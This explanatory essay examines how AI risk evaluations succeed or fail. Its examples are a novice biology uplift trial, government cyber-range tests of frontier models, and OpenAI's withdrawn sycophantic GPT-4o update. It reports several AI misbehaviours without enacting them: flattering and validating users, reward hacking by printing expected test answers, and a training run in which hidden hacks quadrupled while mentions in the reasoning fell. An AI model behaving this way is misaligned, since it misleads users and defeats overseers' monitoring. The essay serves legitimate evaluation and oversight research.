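Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested directly whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading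 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

Every participant had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the middle three. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

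| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02–1.60) |

(The intervals for growing cells are approximations calculated from the published counts.)

On the main outcome, four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the result is consistent with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6 per cent of people to about 12, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

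Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. Its best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, but these are not independent pieces of evidence, because the same people went through the steps in order and an early lead would carry over. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that isn't statistically significant.

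Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

These results are consistent with the question scores, since a model can know more virology than a virologist and still fail to get a beginner through an experiment. But they contradict the inference that a model with expert-level scores must give beginners a very large advantage. The trial is compatible with a twofold advantage on a typical task, but hard to reconcile with a fivefold or tenfold one. Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. Both predictions were far too high, but their ratio,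 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval.

### Wrong advice and missing hands-on skill

The trial seemed at first to show that beginners lacked physical skill. Before they could assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, so most failures appeared to happen during the lab work.

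*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that this was partly a scoring problem. The original rule counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces, even if the person had also asked for several wrong ones. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method of joining them. Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41 per cent instead of 21.

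The AI models had often given wrong advice about the pieces. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and had succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Finishing this task was also the only one of the 22 steps at which the AI group did worse than the internet group, which is consistent with the models having misled people.

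*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks they could do at a computer. Benchmark tasks like these come with clearly written problems. In Active Site's laboratory, participants had to work out for themselves what to tell the model, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed poorly on badly written requests. A benchmark that supplies well-written questions won't detect this kind of failure, however hard the biology is.

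Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to protect against misuse, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, a skill that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, and the organisers had expected far fewer to succeed. But assembling DNA and producing a virus were harder than expected, so the trial doesn't show that laboratory skill is unimportant. Jia and Rodriguez both write for SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test and so has a stake in the view that knowledge matters, although the notebook counts don't depend on that view.

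The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants did most of their work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI safety expert told the Financial Times of a possible "'Mythos' moment" for biology, a sudden jump like the one an Anthropic model had made in hacking.

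### From hacking puzzles to hardened networks

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Some of the best evidence about it comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that has built increasingly difficult hacking tests since 2023.

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. A program can mark the answer instantly. A correct answer is also much better evidence of ability than one in a biology quiz, because the model can normally get the text only by breaking in. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview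 solved them 73 per cent of the time.

Each puzzle tests a particular skill, but an attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

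A model's success at single steps poorly predicts its success at a whole attack. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it would finish about 19 per cent of its attacks (0.95³²). With a 99 per cent chance at each step, it would finish about 72 per cent. A gain of four percentage points on a test of single skills could therefore make a network attack almost four times as likely to succeed. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so this formula is unsuitable for prediction, but it explains why AISI needed a longer test.

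The Last Ones was still easier than a real company network because it had no security staff and few defensive tools, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It also warned that tests without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

AISI's next tests were harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers had modelled likely threats and put the design through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in and completed the attack in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes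 All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were below 78 per cent, a run of 12 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that users of the public version would face. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

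| Type of test | A recent result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert puzzles | Mythos Preview solves 73% | Chaining many steps together |
| Weakly defended network | Mythos Preview completes 3 of 10 runs | Strong security, defenders, penalties for alarms |
| Hardened network | GPT-6.2 Astra completes 12 of 12 runs | Defenders who respond |
| Real software | GPT-6 Astra finds and exploits unknown flaws | The harm an attacker would do with them |

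Abraham Kaplan's worry applies less to cyber risk than to biology, because what is easy to score is very close to what people fear. Realistic cyber tests are also easier to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and AISI can run the next model on the same network. Active Site's trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and a trial of the next model would need new beginners.

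### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at the public evidence on both abilities and reached a much firmer conclusion about writing exploits than about finding flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models write exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because early comparisons used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. Other comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview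 that was similar to GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range in AISI's first published evaluation, but Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Even exploit scores can make a model look less capable than it is. The ExploitGym benchmark gives models 898 real flaws and asks them to take control of the software through each one. Its creators estimate that this is possible for only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws, so Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as a perfect score. By that measure, a model that scored 60 per cent would have exploited about 92 per cent of the flaws that could be exploited this way.

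Epoch AI had no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws, probably because finding flaws is harder to score than exploiting them. A program can confirm that an exploit works by checking whether the model obtained a secret piece of text. If a model reports a suspicious line of code that isn't on the answer key, somebody has to investigate whether the model made a mistake or found a new flaw. In this case, which tests exist does seem to depend on how easy they are to score, even though cybersecurity as a whole suits automatic scoring well.

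Epoch AI examined records of real flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The increase may reflect heavier use of AI as well as better models, since Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

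Software that people had already searched thoroughly gives a better comparison. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly tried several AI tools before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. The popular benchmarks don't measure these abilities, which could matter a great deal to a defender with limited staff.

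### How OpenAI classified Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

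On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule this out. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training. A separate security incident was also a reason for the wider slowdown.

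On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at this level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that these flaws might have appeared in the training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

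The new version was possible because people publish newly discovered software flaws all the time, which gives testers fresh questions with known answers. Biologists can't refresh their tests as easily, because a realistic new question about making a dangerous virus may be dangerous to publish.

Besides running benchmarks, OpenAI had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, an intensive kind of test that its policy calls a deep dive. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into attacks that escaped the browser's protective barrier and gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These slower tests confirmed the concern 25 days after the quick tests had raised it. AISI's results on Zero Energy later provided independent support, although Zero Energy is a simulated network and not one of the "real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's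 definition.

A model's hacking ability is only part of the risk to the public, because safeguards can stop people from using it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success on each try, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The real figure could be much lower, since OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some requests after the model has accepted them. It could also be higher for a skilled attacker. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with real software and weeks of expert work, but its estimate of the safeguards is a pass rate that depends heavily on the choice of prompts and scorer.

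### Which way the quick tests erred

Biology questions probably overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner in a laboratory. The size of the error is uncertain because so few people finished the trial. The same questions may be more accurate for newer models that give sounder advice. Anthropic may have introduced protections slightly before its models posed this danger.

In cybersecurity, the quick tests more often understated danger. Saturated benchmarks made Mythos Preview look no better than GPT-5.5 when it was well ahead at writing exploits. The easier networks were too easy to attack, which might have made models look more dangerous than they were, but within eight months two models had successfully attacked a hardened network too. It is still unclear whether they could do so while skilled defenders tried to stop them, or how much better the new models are at finding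 flaws for the same money.

Doubt also lasted much longer in biology. OpenAI settled its question about Astra in less than a month. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out serious biological help from Claude Opus 4, and it still called the evidence on its models ambiguous when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. While doubt lasts, the risk a developer reports depends mostly on its policy for doubtful cases.

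GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, because the trials take too long to fit into companies' release schedules. It identifies a shortage of people who can run them well, more than money, as the main obstacle. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out the following February, when the models it tested were no longer the newest. Regular trials would have the same delay, but they would show whether beginners can do more as benchmark scores rise. The results might still not reflect what a real attacker could do, since an attacker would have more time and a stronger motive than a paid volunteer but would first have to find a laboratory.

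## Harms that surfaced where no evaluation was looking

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update that it had started releasing four days earlier, because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company had tested the update in several ways, and most of the results looked good. Within a week it published two accounts of the episode, which together explain fairly well what the tests missed.

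### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy.

In the later stages of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

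OpenAI's usual checks before a release fall into four groups.

| Check | What it covers | Outcome for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
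| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Other staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

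This incident is better evidence than most because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Testing for it was presumably feasible too, since OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its release process within days of the withdrawal.

### Why the good numbers prevailed

A few experts had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

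The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, which were one of the things the trial measured. Users may give a thumbs-up to a response that flatters them, whether or not it is right, so a larger trial would have had the same problem.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose 10,000 people had tried the update and 15 of them had become unhealthily attached to it. Even if all 15 had come to serious harm, a slight increase in everyone else's satisfaction would have raised the average.

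Abraham Kaplan's law of the instrument, that people tend to rely on the tools they already have, explains part of this. OpenAI already had the buttons, the trial and the automated tests, but no score for an expert's unease. It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour "even if these issues aren't perfectly quantifiable today".

But OpenAI's accounts also support other explanations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two, blames too much attention to short-term feedback, and a company that sells a chatbot has an obvious motive to believe evidence that people enjoy it. The second account adds that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. If the people designing the safety tests were mainly thinking about malicious users, they could have overlooked harm to well-meaning ones without ever preferring an easy test to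 a hard one. (OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its policy on severe risks that same month, but a policy about thousands of deaths would probably not have covered flattery anyway.)

### An earlier warning about heavy users

OpenAI had paid for a slow, difficult measurement of a related danger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, trace it to a more humanlike voice that the company introduced in May 2024. Outside testers thanked the voice more often than the text version and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

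That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find", unlike Kaplan's drunkard, who searches only where there is light. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

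This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may also use a chatbot more. But the finding was a reason to be careful, and the researchers published it in March 2025, a month before the flattering update. They suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to three employees, some of their colleagues doubted the study's size and design. The idea made no progress for months, until there were reports of severe effects on some users. OpenAI had added break reminders by October 2025.

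The warning was at least partly right. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. These cases are allegations and don't establish how often ChatGPT causes harm. Still, in spring 2025 OpenAI had relevant evidence from a costly study and did little with it, so a better test would not have been enough.

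By contrast, OpenAI paused some work on Astra after early signs that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's policy set a threshold for hacking and consequences for crossing it, but for emotional reliance the company had only a research team. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they suggest that what a company has promised to do about a result matters as much as whether it can measure the danger.

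### The tests OpenAI added

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It also estimated how many users were affected and how much a new version of GPT-5 had improved.

| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Answers failing the automated test, August version → October version | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
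|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 73% → 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% → 3% | 42% |

(The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so ordinary failure rates would be much lower.)

Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares of users into about 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. OpenAI warns that even small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its estimates a great deal. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of 800 million users, it would add 400,000 people to the count.

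The automated test also showed a larger improvement than the clinicians found. For psychosis and similar emergencies, the automated failure rate fell by 89 per cent between August and October. The clinicians measured the improvement from an older model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor answers, the August version would have given at most 75 and the October version about 8. That would be a fall of 92 per cent, but the clinicians found a fall of 39 per cent.

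The two results may differ because the measurements used different conversations and possibly different standards. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and random disagreement tends to make a real improvement look smaller. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so answers may score well on the automated test by following the guides closely, even if a psychiatrist would not rate them highly. Both measurements showed an improvement, but a reader who saw only the automated scores would probably think the problem was almost solved.

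OpenAI later began to simulate long conversations, in which a simulated user reacts to the model and every reply counts towards the score. This broadens coverage, since most published safety benchmarks consist of one message and one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on the simulated self-harm conversations than the model it was replacing, but that a live trial with users found no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI released the update and said it would investigate why the two tests disagreed.

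A reassuring live trial had again outweighed a worrying sign from another test. This time, though, the trial measured the harm itself. How much it proves depends on its size, because the relevant conversations are rare. Suppose the old and new models each received a million messages. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 500 messages to each would contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the old model answered 5 per cent of these badly and the new model 7 per cent, OpenAI would expect 25 bad answers from the old model and 35 from the new. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

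### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

The GPT-4o update went wrong partly because nobody was measuring sycophancy. A measure can also work well at first and then fail because developers train a model on it, as happened in an experiment described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. A monitor can catch this if the model writes "I'll just print what the test expects" in its reasoning.

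Google examined a small training run, separate from any model it released, that had put pressure on the written reasoning as well as the answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

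If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start the figures would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacking increased by about a quarter, and the number of hidden hacks quadrupled. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a 10 per cent fall in hacking, even if it caught every mention. One that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61 per cent fall. Google could detect the increase because it also examined the solutions. That may be much harder for tasks such as research advice, where a bad answer can look just like a good one.

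Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence comes from very few runs, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a large model.

This is an example of Goodhart's law more than of Abraham Kaplan's law of the instrument. Reading the reasoning was a sensible measure, since at the start it would have revealed 89 out of 100 hacks, and Google could preserve much of its value by not training on it. That wouldn't have fixed OpenAI's automated tests, which would have missed sycophancy even if OpenAI had never trained a model on them. The thumbs-up button was a poor guide to whether an answer was good for someone, and OpenAI also trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups.

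Another example from Cheng is closer to Kaplan's law. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its plans from a monitor. According to Cheng, nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. Cheng doesn't report that the model used this ability to deceive anyone, so this is a gap in testing and not a known harm.

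### What incidents can and cannot prove

A single incident can prove that a gap in testing existed and help explain it. OpenAI's accounts show that a company can release a faulty model when scores are good and users are satisfied, even though its experts are uneasy. But OpenAI wrote these accounts itself, and a missing test is a less embarrassing explanation than a wish to please customers.

Incidents are a poor guide to how common such gaps in testing are, because hazards that tests catch before release seldom make the news. Suppose 200 hazards arise in a year, and companies test for 180 of them. If the tests catch 95 per cent of those, 9 will escape, along with the 20 that nobody tested for. Untested hazards would then cause 20 of the 29 incidents, or 69 per cent, even though they were only a tenth of all hazards.

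Hindsight also makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that 90 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones make expert testers uneasy. If testers were uneasy about an update, the chance that it had a serious fault would be only 14 per cent. Releasing it at those odds wouldn't be absurd, though with 500 million users it would be worth taking a few more days to find out what was bothering the testers.

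Sycophancy was a foreseeable risk, because OpenAI's own rules for its models already prohibited it, but the company could not easily have known how severe the problem would be. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to list known limitations even when announcing small updates. If companies did this consistently and included the concerns they had not tested, outsiders could count how many of those concerns later proved justified.

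## Attempts to design evaluations from the risk first

In April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it. To avoid such gaps, some researchers want developers to start from a risk, decide what evidence would reveal it, and only then choose or build a test. Others want developers to disclose more about their tests, or to let outsiders do the testing. Most of these proposals are too new for anyone to know whether they make risk estimates more accurate.

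### One claim, from concept to score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) argues that people who evaluate AI should borrow from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Its framework has four levels, which the table applies to a claim an AI company might make: "this model does not help novices make biological weapons".

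| Level | Applied to the claim |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean by a term | "Help" could mean facts, encouragement, saved time or fewer mistakes |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition with observable signs | More beginners complete the laboratory steps for building a virus with the model than with only the internet |
| Instrument: the procedure for measuring those signs | A randomised trial with harmless versions of each step |
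| Measurement: the resulting numbers | The success rates of the two groups |

A company that worked down this table would first choose a test in the third row. Suppose it already has a virology quiz. Wallach and colleagues let evaluators reuse an existing instrument if they can show it is valid enough for the new purpose. The quiz would not meet that standard, because the definition compares two groups of people and only the model takes the quiz. The company could still use the quiz as a proxy if models with higher scores reliably gave beginners more help. Active Site's laboratory trial can't show this, because everyone in its AI group had access to the same models. Showing it would take several trials, using models with different scores.

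*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim and requires stronger evidence the further that claim goes beyond what was measured. It lists five kinds of validity, and the quiz has trouble with at least three. The quiz questions leave out physical skills (content validity). They are also worded clearly, unlike the muddled requests beginners type (external validity). A high score may also reflect general knowledge of biology more than an ability to help anyone (construct validity).

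These objections matter most when a model passes the quiz, because if it failed despite the testers' best efforts, that would still be decent evidence for the company's claim. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl on why a test can support some conclusions and not others: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Both frameworks make some allowance for convenience. Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility may lead evaluators to revise their definition. A company that found trials too expensive could redefine help as "correct answers to virology questions", and its quiz would then be acceptable. Salaudeen and colleagues also let evaluators work backwards from an existing measurement to a narrower claim, because nobody can build a new test for every claim. That is honest if the company makes only the narrower claim,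 such as "the model answered 40 per cent of these questions correctly". But the company still has to decide whether to release the model, and it can't do that from the narrower claim alone.

There is little evidence that either framework leads to better evaluations. Both papers rely on worked examples and don't compare evaluators who used the framework with those who didn't. Khan and Hadfield-Menell drew on both frameworks when they found that a model's privacy ranking depended mostly on the choice of benchmark, so the approach can at least expose bad tests that people already use.

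### Weighting failures by how often they come up

Even a valid test can mislead if its users treat rare and common problems alike. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

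| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two published results, for violence and sexual content, don't follow from the printed prevalences. Both come out exactly if the two prevalences are exchanged, so somebody probably swapped them. In the published results, violence is almost ten times as frequent as sexual content, but recomputing with the printed prevalences makes sexual content about six times as frequent as violence. The general argument holds either way, since all four refusal rates are above 80 per cent while the recomputed frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

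The two inputs also need to describe the same kind of message. For example, multiplying OpenAI's 2025 estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking by its model's failure rate on that subject would overstate the problem, because the test used deliberately difficult conversations. Benchmark requests may also be more or less extreme than those in WildChat, where a "violent" request could be for a scene in a novel.

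The formula also leaves out severity. Suppose one message in ten million asks for serious help with a biological weapon, and a model complies with half of these requests. The calibrated frequency would be 0.00000005, about 180,000 times lower than the figure for sexual content. A company using this frequency to rank dangers would put biological weapons last, although a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. Yu and colleagues separately recommend multiplying likelihood by severity, but they found that most benchmarks don't grade severity, so defensible grades would have to be created first.

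Rare requests are also hard to count. If a random sample of a million messages contains none of a certain kind, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. A service that handles a billion messages a day could then receive about 3,000 such requests daily. People planning an attack may also avoid a chatbot if they know its conversations are public. Frequency weighting therefore works best for common harms of moderate severity, and for catastrophes it can be worse than no weighting.

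### What developers would have to disclose

Readers can spot the swapped prevalences only because Yu and colleagues published the numbers behind their results. Developers often omit such details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and wrote a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Among other things, a developer that follows it must disclose:

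- the threat model behind the test, and any result that would rule a dangerous ability in or out;
- the number and type of questions, with an example question and answer;
- how it scored the answers, and whether anyone compared an AI judge with human graders;
- which version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were switched on;
- the uncertainty in the results, and how humans did on the same test or why no comparison was possible;
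- what would prove its conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

The item about safeguards prevents the common mistake of reading refusals as ignorance. A model that refuses to answer biology questions gets a low score, but someone who later gets around its safeguards could obtain the answers. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

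STREAM is voluntary, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a rubric for grading developers' reports. There is little public evidence of how well later reports comply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mildly encouraging. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. McCaslin and colleagues want this kind of information, although OpenAI's clarification concerns alignment, not biology. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of recommended practice, still describes reporting as weak.

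A developer could comply fully with STREAM and still have chosen the wrong test, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting. It also applies only to tests a company has run, so a company that runs no biology benchmarks has nothing to report. McCaslin and colleagues started with chemical and biological benchmarks partly because experts have studied these dangers well and broadly agree on the thresholds. They too chose risks that are easier to measure, though they expect that extending the standard to cyberattacks would be fairly simple.

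Disclosure can still make a poor choice of test easier to notice. If the recipe company had printed one question from its ingredient quiz, readers would have known that its 96 per cent score came from multiple-choice questions and had little to do with conversations.

### Outside assessors and their own tools

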